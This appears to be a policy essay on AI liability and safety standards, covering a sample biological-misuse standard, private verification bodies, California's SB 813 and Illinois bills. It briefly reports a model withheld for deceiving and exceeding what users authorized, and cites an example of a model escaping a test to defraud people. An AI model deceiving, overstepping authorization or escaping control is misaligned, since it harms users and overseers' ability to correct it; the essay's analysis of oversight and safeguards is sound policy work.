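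Tests are still useful. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its internal tests found more deception than in the previous model, and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorized. That decision required only a comparison of two models on the same tests. A standard could similarly require that a new model do no worse than the previous one, but this rule would offer little protection if the previous model was dangerous.

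### A standard for biological misuse

The standard below is an illustration with invented figures, and each row separates what a test can measure from what someone must judge.

| Part | Clause | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | One person with a biology degree, $50,000 and six months tries to make a known pathogen | Nothing | Whether to plan for this attacker or a skilled team |
| Capability | Volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task, half with the model and half with only the internet. Further duties begin unless the results rule out a gain of 5 percentage points or more | Both groups' success rates | Whether the harmless task is difficult in the same ways as the real one, and whether 5 points is the right trigger |
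| Safeguards | Expert testers make 3,000 attempts to obtain prohibited help and never succeed | Successes in those attempts | Whether attackers would try something the testers did not |
| Weight security | A hired team spends three months trying to copy the weights and fails | That team's result | Whether a foreign state would do better |
| Incidents | The developer reports any successful bypass within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt | Time taken to report | Whether a partly helpful answer counts |
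| Evidence | The developer keeps unalterable records, and a reviewer repeats 300 of the attempts | Whether the results match | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The volunteers would use a version of the model with its refusals removed, so that the capability test measured what an attacker could get from a stolen or jailbroken copy. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The measured gain is 10 percentage points, but the true gain could be between roughly zero and 20, so the further duties apply.

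Even a useless model would require the safeguards. If 10 people succeeded in each group, the margin of error would be about 8 points, too wide to rule out a gain of 5. To rule it out, the developer would need about 280 people per group, even if both groups did equally well. A drafter could raise the trigger to 10 points and accept more risk, or make developers pay for the larger trial. Many developers would probably skip the trial and adopt the safeguards, which would be reasonable if the safeguards were cheap. The model that OpenAI described in June 2026 as a meaningful help to novices would have little chance of passing anyway.

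If the expert testers fail in all 3,000 attempts, the true success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but only for people who attack the model as the testers did. Someone who discovers a new jailbreak might succeed every time and publish it, so the incident clause matters as much as the test.

The safety case has to connect these results with the chance of an actual attack. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek prohibited help and the model's refusals and filters fail once in 1,000 attempts. Account monitoring misses 1 in 10 of the people who get through, and 1 in 100 of those it misses would go on to make and release a pathogen. If the layers fail independently, the chance of an attack is

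1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000 a year.

But if the disguise that gets past the filters always gets past the monitoring too, the second layer adds nothing and the chance is 1 in 100. OpenAI relies on layers of this kind, and a reviewer should ask for evidence that the layers fail for different reasons. Only the filters' failure rate in this calculation comes from a test. The other figures are estimates, and the number of people who want to make a pathogen is close to a guess.

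Suppose the statute sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year. A developer passes the standard if its model falls below the capability trigger. It also passes if the model meets the safeguard, security and reporting clauses and a qualified reviewer accepts the argument that the remaining risk is under the limit. An open-weight model could pass only by the first route, because its users can remove the safeguards. No experiment can establish that 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. If ten developers each ran that risk, the public would face about a 1% chance of an attack every year, so the legislature should choose the limit based on the industry's combined risk.

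### Keeping the standard current

A standard that depends on particular tests and jailbreaks will quickly become outdated. The simplest remedy is an expiry date, which forces someone to reconsider the standard even if nothing has gone wrong. If compliance protects developers from lawsuits and that protection ends when the standard expires, they have a reason to help write a new version. But if the standard only imposes duties, developers benefit from delay, because they are free of those duties until a new version is written. In that case, the drafter should keep the old duties in force until new ones replace them.

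Fixed dates can also be too slow. Less than three months passed between the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's guidelines for training, and a standard set to last two years might not have reflected what was learned. An incident trigger would require a review within, say, 60 days of any escape or successful bypass above a stated severity. But a developer could avoid a stricter standard by classifying its incidents as minor, and the trigger would not help with a danger that gives no warning. An expiry date would require a review even without an incident, so the two work better together.

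A statute can also incorporate outside standards. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the California and European rules, draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A statute could adopt a particular dated edition, which gives certainty but can become outdated. If it instead adopts whatever edition is current, the requirements change with the standard, but a private committee can then change people's legal rights without a legislative vote, and courts in some American states object to that. The requirements under Europe's "state of the art" clause also change without amendment, though a developer may learn only afterward that its methods had fallen behind.

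These methods suit different parts of the text. The legislature should define which threats the text covers and set the acceptable level of risk, because those are political choices that need not change every year. A technical annex could contain the tests and pass marks. It would expire annually and be open to revision sooner after a serious incident. Citing a dated edition of an outside standard is most useful for methods that change slowly, such as record-keeping.

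Every revision also raises the question of which version applies to models already in use. Ball notes that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, so a rule that fixed a developer's duties for a model on its release date would soon refer to a model that no longer existed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update its European reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities. A hybrid regime could give developers 90 days to bring every model they still operate up to the new version. They could not do this for weights they had already published, so the standard for an open release has to account for later improvements in how people use the model.

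## Choose who sets the standard and who checks compliance

The standard for biological misuse sketched above relies on a qualified reviewer, who accepts or rejects the developer's argument that the remaining risk is low enough. Somebody has to decide who is qualified, pay for the review and deal with a reviewer who approves everything. Somebody also has to choose the tests in the technical annex and replace them when they stop working. The law can give one organization both jobs, overseeing reviewers and maintaining the tests, or divide them.

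### Agencies, self-regulators and regulatory markets

A public agency is the obvious candidate. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold, and a model that failed could not stay on the market. An agency does not need developers' money, and elected officials can replace its leaders. Its weakness is expertise, because developers can pay researchers far more than a government can.

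The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and members' fees fund the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of the rules and hears appeals against punishments. FINRA is the only body of its kind, so a broker that dislikes its inspectors cannot hire different ones. FINRA can afford to lose the fees of a firm it expels because it has more than 3,000 members, whereas a similar body for frontier AI might depend on five or six companies for nearly all its income.

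Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a less centralized system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to meet it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of them. The regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalize violations, and could invent new methods that used AI. In a passage that Ball quotes, Hadfield and Clark say companies would compare the regulators' cost and efficiency and could switch between them. A regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its license.

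One regulator might protect water systems by hiring people to attack replicas of them, while another might use AI agents to read a developer's logs around the clock. If the second method caught more attacks for less money, developers would switch to it without waiting for a legislature to approve the change. A single agency might have kept using one method for years.

This works best when the government can measure the outcome, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose each client of a strict regulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a lax one has a 1 in 100 chance. If both regulators have five clients, the strict one has about a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, but the lax one still has about a 60% chance. The government could therefore learn little from a clean record about which regulator was doing its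 job. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually set targets for the number of incidents that cause injury or property damage. Those are more common, and counting near misses as well would give the government more data, provided developers reported them honestly.

### Ball's framework

Ball took much of his April 2025 framework from Hadfield and Clark, but he made it voluntary and offered protection from lawsuits to attract developers. The framework has two layers above the developer.

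Ball's proposal puts a government commission at the top. It would license private verification bodies, investigate them, audit them periodically and renew or revoke their licenses. It would judge applicants on technical ability, legal credibility and independence from the industry. A federal commission would include the heads of agencies with AI expertise, such as NIST, and people appointed by Congress and the president. A state commission could include the state's attorney general and the leaders of its public research universities. Ball would not give the commission broad power to make rules, because he worries about political interference and about an agency that keeps expanding its mission.

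Each verification body would publish its own technical standards for safety and security, certify developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. Ball wants several bodies, partly so that they compete on cost and partly so that some can specialize. One could serve start-ups that build agents on other companies' models, and another could serve developers of open-weight models, with standards suited to models that nobody can monitor. Competitors might violate antitrust law if they exchanged safety information directly, so a verification body could also pass it between them.

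A certified developer would receive a safe harbor from all tort claims over harm that other people did by misusing its models. If the developer in the water attack had a certificate, the people who fell ill could not win damages from it by proving that its account monitoring was careless. Ball makes several exceptions:

- The developer loses the safe harbor if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would have no protection if it had told its auditors that the monitoring was running when it had switched the system off.
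- First-party harm stays under ordinary tort law. Ball's own example is a model that escapes from an internal test and defrauds people, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in.
- Duties under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, are unaffected.

A verification body can withdraw protection from a developer that stops complying. If the body is negligent, for example by ignoring a client's violations, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified then loses protection.

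Ball also describes weaker versions. The safe harbor could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above it, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit, which is difficult because damage is usually established through lawsuits. Another version replaces the safe harbor with a presumption that covers all tort claims. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

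The threshold version suits catastrophic harm much better than the full one. A developer would get relief from the ordinary misuse claims it worries about most often, and victims of a disaster would still have a chance of winning in court. Illinois' SB 3444 does the reverse by protecting developers only when the harm is very large.

Ball thinks the private bodies' main advantages over an ordinary regulator are lower costs, better information and the ability to treat different kinds of company differently. He adds that a certificate could be worth more to a developer than any fine, because a bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier will care about its reputation. If he is right, some developers would seek certificates even without the safe harbor. California's legislature later relied on this possibility.

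### Would collective revocation stop a race to the bottom?

If developers choose who checks them, they may choose whoever is easiest to satisfy. Ball proposes collective revocation to address this. In his example, two developers use the most lenient body on the market. When one causes a major harm, the commission revokes the body's license, and the other developer loses its protection too. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients.

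Whether the threat works depends on what a developer would lose. Suppose protection from misuse claims is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and using a lenient body saves it $50 million a year in testing and delays. Suppose also that using the lenient body adds a 5% chance each year of losing protection because of another client's disaster. If getting a new certificate elsewhere takes two years, the developer would lose $400 million, for an expected cost of $20 million a year. It would still choose the lenient body unless the added chance of losing protection rose above 12.5% a year.

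If the developer could get a new certificate in three months, it would lose only $50 million, and the expected cost would fall to $2.5 million, so the threat would hardly matter. A longer wait makes the threat stronger, but it also makes the commission less willing to carry it out, because careful companies would spend two years unprotected for something they did not do. Developers would notice this reluctance, and if they expected the commission to revoke the license in only half of the cases that deserved it, the expected cost of the two-year wait would drop from $20 million to $10 million.

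The problem is worst when most of the industry uses the same body. Revocation would then remove nearly every developer's protection at once, so the commission would be least likely to use it. A developer that understood this might join the most popular lenient body, expecting to keep its protection, which is the behavior Ball wants to prevent.

Financial auditing offers an imperfect precedent. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction, later overturned by the Supreme Court, for destroying Enron documents. That left four large firms to audit most big companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted wrongdoing over fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors accepted $456 million and outside supervision instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed it. Revoking a license would be less drastic than closing an audit firm, because developers that lost a safe harbor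 could carry on under ordinary negligence law, as they do today. It would still be hard on clients that had planned their insurance around the safe harbor.

Ball accepts that collective revocation is blunt and thinks the commission will therefore use it only for serious misconduct. But the commission would then need milder penalties for lesser misconduct. It could fine a verification body, stop it from taking new clients or suspend it from one kind of work. The SEC did something similar in 2015, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's agreed to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year.

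A drafter could also treat the clients differently. The one that caused the harm would lose its protection immediately, while the others would keep theirs for six months if they passed an emergency audit by another body. Limiting how many frontier developers one body may certify would also help, although there may be too few good bodies to do this.

Revocation also needs a start date. If it applies only to later injuries, it doesn't help the people hurt in the disaster that prompted it. But if it applies retroactively, a careful client could face claims for a period when it believed it was protected. The fairest rule is probably to apply revocation retroactively only to the developer responsible for the disaster, and only if that developer knew or should have known that its certificate was unsound.

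### How California's shield shrank

California moved this idea closer to law, but the result is much weaker than what Ball's paper proposed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill was originally about how long occupational therapists keep patients' records. In March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney replaced that text with a plan for private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

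| Version | Who approves the checkers | What the checkers do | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certify developers under the checker's own plan | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general, with rules on conflicts of interest | Certify particular models and applications | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
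| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify models and applications | None listed |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a commission that also writes standards | Assess whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (signed) | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks for companies that choose to hire them | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

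The first version would have given defendants an affirmative defense. They could have defeated a claim by proving only that the system was certified when the injury occurred. This defense was broader than Ball's safe harbor because it covered accidents as well as misuse and would have protected even grossly negligent companies.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, read the defense as protecting anyone who used a certified system. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have won damages from the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death. Such a company would also have had a reason not to investigate problems, since not knowing about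 them would help it show that it had not intended harm.

Two sets of opponents objected to the liability shield itself. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, said that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a certifier's standards, and that victims should not lose their rights because those standards were poor. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave the example of an armed drone that accidentally shot down an airliner. It argued that the shield would protect the drone's developer even if the attorney general had already begun to remove the certifier's designation. The coalition wanted the legislature to require regulation instead of offering immunity to companies that volunteered for it.

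Business groups opposed the bill as well, even though it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning, that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying organizations. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers not to decide too early who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort.

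The committee's staff also found weak controls on the certifiers. Each would have audited its own independence and sent the results to the attorney general, who could not change a certifier's plan and had to designate at least one applicant. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. The staff expected certifiers that competed for business to lower their standards, contrary to the "race to the top for transparency and safety" promised in the bill's findings.

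McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) then warned that the presumption could make trials more complex, which might cost the courts hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is a small sum for California, but the attorney general's costs were unknown and could be significant.

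By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption either. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a state commission that would designate the checkers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and lists no effect on lawsuits. The Judiciary Committee's objections explain why McNerney weakened the shield in 2025. The analysis gives no reason for the later removal of the presumption, but the consumer groups' continuing opposition is a plausible one. TechNet then complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", which was fair because the bill now offered developers only a certificate.

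The next version more sensibly had a commission write the standards and private auditors apply them. There would have been two levels of standards, one for meeting California law and one for going substantially beyond it. A lenient auditor could have checked compliance poorly but could not have lowered the standard. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could understand AI in health care, finance, transportation and every other field covered. The Assembly committee's staff suggested adding specialist working groups, but on August 24 the bill's author instead removed the commission and both levels of standards. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the changes with no votes against. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

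### What the signed act does

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how organizations apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they can lose the designation. According to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the act takes effect on January 1, so the law could be in force for a year before California has any IVOs. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes to its funding, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. If the agency takes until its deadline, the first reports will not arrive until 2029.

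Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The state does not write standards, but the agency must convene working groups to help identify existing ones. Those groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which partly addresses the Chamber's complaint that the first version excluded industry.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do already. The clause is also oddly broad, since it does not require that an IVO performed the audit and does not mention the result. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and a victim could cite the same audit to show that the developer knew about a weakness and did not fix it.

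The software industry still thought the clause did too much. Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent two weeks before the signing, said that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard or how a court would know which one applied. The trade group also feared that companies would have to buy audits defensively, because a jury might wonder why a defendant had none. It asked the legislature to say that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the act provides only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability.

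The act is most likely to work if juries come to expect audits, as the industry fears. Developers would then buy them, and the voluntary scheme would achieve some of what a compulsory one would. But this depends on lawsuits reaching a jury, and most settle first. For now the act is better understood as a licensing system for auditors than as a hybrid regime, because passing an audit brings no defined legal protection.

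A companion bill, AB 1405, was meant to provide a registry of AI auditors. In July 2026 it was still in a Senate committee, and SB 813, as then written, would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. The signed version of SB 813 has no such condition. In a joint letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without settled procedures or rules of conduct. They said auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. Under SB 813, an IVO can lose its designation but faces no fine, and a victim who relied on a careless audit would have to sue under existing law.

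### Compulsory audits in Illinois and the White House accord

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the governor signaled that he would sign it. The bill requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to all the materials reasonably necessary and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The report must also name the people who did the audit and explain how they managed conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary.

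These audits will catch a developer that ignores its own safety plan. They are less likely to catch a bad plan, because each developer writes its own, as under California's SB 53, and the auditor has no stated duty to assess its quality. Illinois therefore requires audits but sets only a minimal standard for the plans, while California requires no audits and sets no standard of its own.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance, which opposed California's voluntary system. Members don't necessarily share their trade group's position, but the contrast suggests large developers may object less to an audit of their own promises than to state-approved experts who use their own methods.

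In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed an auditor for being too critical might embarrass itself, but it would not break the law by breaking the accord. The promise could still matter in a negligence case, because if all the leading developers have an outside auditor, a victim can argue that a careful company would have one and act on its findings.

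### Can a checker be independent of its client?

The developer chooses its checker under Ball's framework and under both states' laws. The credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis show what can go wrong. Banks that turned home loans into securities hired and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could try another, and an agency usually earned its full fee only if it issued a rating. The ratings also had legal value because many rules on what banks and pension funds could hold depended on them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

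Another cause, besides payment, was the assumption in the agencies' models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Even an honest analyst could have made that mistake, but the agencies had less reason to question the assumption because they could lose a client by being strict and had little to lose if they were wrong.

SB 813 deals with part of this problem. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Such a rule would have stopped rating agencies from earning more when they issued a rating, but a bank could still have taken its next deal elsewhere. Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay $10 million a year. If it fails one, it still collects this year's $10 million but may lose a third of its income from next year onward. Rating agencies had many smaller customers, but there are so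 few frontier developers that each will be a major client for whichever IVO checks it.

The act also requires that an IVO not be controlled by its client or depend on it for operations or management. The agency could interpret this strictly, for example by limiting the share of income an IVO may earn from one client. But there are only a few possible clients, and a 20% limit would require an IVO to have at least five of them or find other work. Annual reports on funding will help outsiders spot a problem, but disclosure has limits, since investors bought the securities even though they knew that banks paid the rating agencies.

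Ball's safeguards mainly address individuals' conflicts of interest. He suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would prevent an auditor from profiting when a developer's share price rises. None of them would have helped much at a rating agency, where the pressure came from the firm's need for repeat business. The rules also make it harder to hire the people who understand frontier models best.

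Taking the choice of checker away from the developer would be more effective. A public body could assign an IVO to each developer for a fixed term of, say, four years and pay it from a levy on the whole industry. The IVO would earn the same amount whether the developer passed or failed, and the developer could not replace it early. Anthropic's June 2026 framework goes partway by suggesting pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer, and would let evaluators publish their criticisms, subject to limits on confidential information. In 2010 the United States Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate new securities of the kind that had failed, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their own rating agencies.

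If the government assigned private bodies to developers, developers could no longer reward a body for finding a cheaper or better method. The government would therefore have to judge quality when it made the next assignments, which requires some of the expertise that private bodies are supposed to supply. A bad match would also last for years unless the developer could appeal.

Developers also have less reason to join a voluntary regime if they cannot choose who checks them. Few would probably accept an assigned IVO under the signed version of SB 813, which offers only a certificate and some evidence for a jury. A legislature that wants strict and independent checking must therefore either make it compulsory or give developers that pass more protection in court.

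## Decide what compliance is worth in court

Legislatures can protect compliant developers to varying degrees, from letting them show the jury their certificate to barring victims' claims entirely. To compare these protections, suppose the developer in the water attack held a valid certificate, but the checks behind it missed the relevant fault.

The verification body had tested the developer's account monitoring by sending suspicious requests from single accounts, and the monitoring caught nearly all of them. The gang spread its requests over 40 accounts, and the monitoring never compared accounts. Two competitors already linked related accounts. Three hundred people fell ill, and their losses came to $60 million.

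### What compliance is worth already

A court today would accept the certificate as evidence of care, but not as proof. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two coal barges had sunk in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. Their tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice usually amounts to reasonable care, but that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. By the same reasoning, the developer could cite its certificate, and the victims could respond by pointing to the two competitors that did better.

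In court, breaking a safety law counts for more than following one. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by law was negligent in itself. Most states apply this rule, called negligence per se, if legislators wrote the law to prevent the kind of accident that happened and protect the kind of person who was harmed. California uses a softer version, in which the court presumes negligence but the defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

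Victims of a developer that broke its own SB 53 framework might therefore be able to use the violation as part of an ordinary negligence case. They could not sue under SB 53 itself, because only the attorney general can enforce the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Either side could win the negligence case, since the developer would reply that the legislature was trying to prevent much larger disasters than the one in dispute, and that a plan the developer wrote for itself is a poor measure of the care that everyone owes.

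Kierans and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Developers do take a risk by ignoring such standards, but the force is modest because most cases settle and a jury may reject any standard it hears about. Kierans and colleagues also recommend linking certification to caps on liability, which would give compliance a much larger effect.

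### From evidence to immunity

The table lists the main options roughly in order of strength and applies each to the water attack.

| Effect of compliance | What the victims must prove | What the developer must prove | What the victims can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | Carelessness, causation and loss | Nothing, though it can show the jury its certificate | All $60 million if they win |
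| Rebuttable presumption | The same, plus whatever the statute requires to overcome the presumption | That it held the certificate | All $60 million if they overcome the presumption, otherwise nothing |
| Affirmative defense | Carelessness, causation and loss | Each element of the defense | Nothing if the developer proves the defense, otherwise all $60 million |
| Damages cap of $20 million | Carelessness, causation and loss | That it qualifies for the cap | $20 million, or a third of their losses |
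| Full immunity | That an exception applies, such as fraud | That it met the conditions for immunity | Nothing from the developer unless an exception applies |

Treating compliance as **admissible evidence** changes little. California's SB 813 gives audits roughly this status. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would similarly make a developer's controls, safety protocols and testing relevant to whether its model was defective. The victims in the water attack would still have a reasonable chance of winning. The certificate might even help them if the audit report noted that the developer monitored accounts one at a time.

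**A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care** can be much weaker than it sounds. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence suit, so presuming that the developer was careful leaves the jury's starting point unchanged. In many courts the presumption disappears once the other side produces credible evidence against it. An engineer's testimony that competitors linked related accounts could be enough. Ball thinks his framework would probably keep its broad spirit if it offered a presumption instead of a safe harbor, but that depends on what evidence the statute lets victims use to rebut it.

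A drafter could make a presumption stronger without making it absolute, as Texas does. Under its products liability law, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard. The injured person can overcome this by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. In the water attack, the victims would have to show that testing only single accounts was inadequate, so the jury would examine the weakness that the certification test did not cover.

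**An affirmative defense** moves the burden of proof to the developer, and its strength depends on what the developer has to prove. The first version of SB 813 required proof only of a valid certificate at the time of the injury, so the developer here would have won. If the developer instead had to prove that it met a standard requiring monitoring that could detect coordinated attempts, it would probably lose despite its certificate.

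**A damages cap** lets the court decide fault but limits the payment. It can be better for victims than an affirmative defense, because recovering a third of their losses is better than recovering nothing. But if the attack had done $60 billion of harm, a $20 million cap would amount almost to immunity.

**Full immunity** spares the developer both the trial and the damages. The victims could still sue the gang, the water company or the verification body, if any of them was at fault and had money to pay.

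Stronger protection also makes developers less willing to go beyond the standard. Suppose that linking accounts costs $10 million a year and prevents $30 million a year in expected harm, but the standard does not require it. A developer that expects courts to make it pay for 40% of that harm would link accounts, because doing so avoids $12 million a year in expected liability. If a presumption reduces the share to 25%, linking accounts avoids only $7.5 million, and with immunity it avoids nothing, so in either case the developer would not do it. A legislature should therefore offer strong protection only for meeting a standard it trusts. For standards as new as those for frontier AI, the Texas approach seems the best starting point, because it gives careful developers some certainty and lets victims challenge a bad standard.

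### Three bills that answered the question differently

**California's SB 1047** would have imposed duties on developers without protecting those who complied from liability. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut its model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to avoid critical harm. If a first violation caused injury or damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

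The bill also listed what a court should consider in judging reasonable care, including the quality of the protocol, how closely the developer followed it and how it compared with competitors' protocols. None of these factors was conclusive, so compliance would have counted only as evidence. In the water attack, the comparison with competitors would have favored the victims.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict rules to the large models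 even when nobody used them in risky settings. He criticized the bill's coverage more than the legal effect of compliance.

**The federal RISE Act**, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offered AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. Under the bill (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training, testing and limits, and a model specification, which includes the instructions that shape its behavior. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures.

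Senator Cynthia Lummis' office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that existing law exposes developers to risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, her office also denied that her bill created "blanket immunity" and said licensed professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

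That makes sense when the professional can check the work and pay for mistakes, but less so for a catastrophe. Suppose an engineer uses a model to check the design of a dam, the model misses a fatal flaw, and the dam fails and floods a town. The immunity depends on how the engineer used the product, not on who was hurt, so it would appear to bar claims against the developer by the residents as well as the client. The residents could sue the engineer, but the engineer's insurance might cover only a tiny fraction of the damage.

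The disclosures would give researchers and the public useful information, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety for models. A developer that accurately described an unreliable product could keep its immunity, as long as the developer was not reckless. The bill was still in committee a year after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

**Illinois' SB 3444**, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set easy conditions for shielding developers from liability for catastrophic harm. A developer qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. The last condition leaves a gap because it doesn't cover what the developer does after release. A developer could promise to monitor accounts for attempts to build weapons, switch the monitoring off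 a month after release, and still have followed its protocol "prior to the release". Victims of an attack could then win only by proving that the developer had been reckless.

The bill also gave developers with a similar safety protocol two easier ways to qualify. A developer could agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or sign an agreement letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Neither option required a good result, so a developer could apparently have kept its shield even after the agency found its model dangerous.

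OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). His description overstated the shield, because ordinary tort law would usually still have covered injuries to fewer than 100 people. But it was nearly accurate for the largest disasters, where victims would need compensation most.

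OpenAI, the only prominent developer to support SB 3444, disavowed the bill's central bargain. In May, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped to align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for approval. The bill never left committee, and Illinois passed SB 315 instead.

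More recent proposals would make developers easier to sue. Under the strict liability bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) drafted for states, compliance would be no defense to a claim for compensation. In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation to help people harmed by AI sue its developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### The SAFETY Act and the Las Vegas shooting

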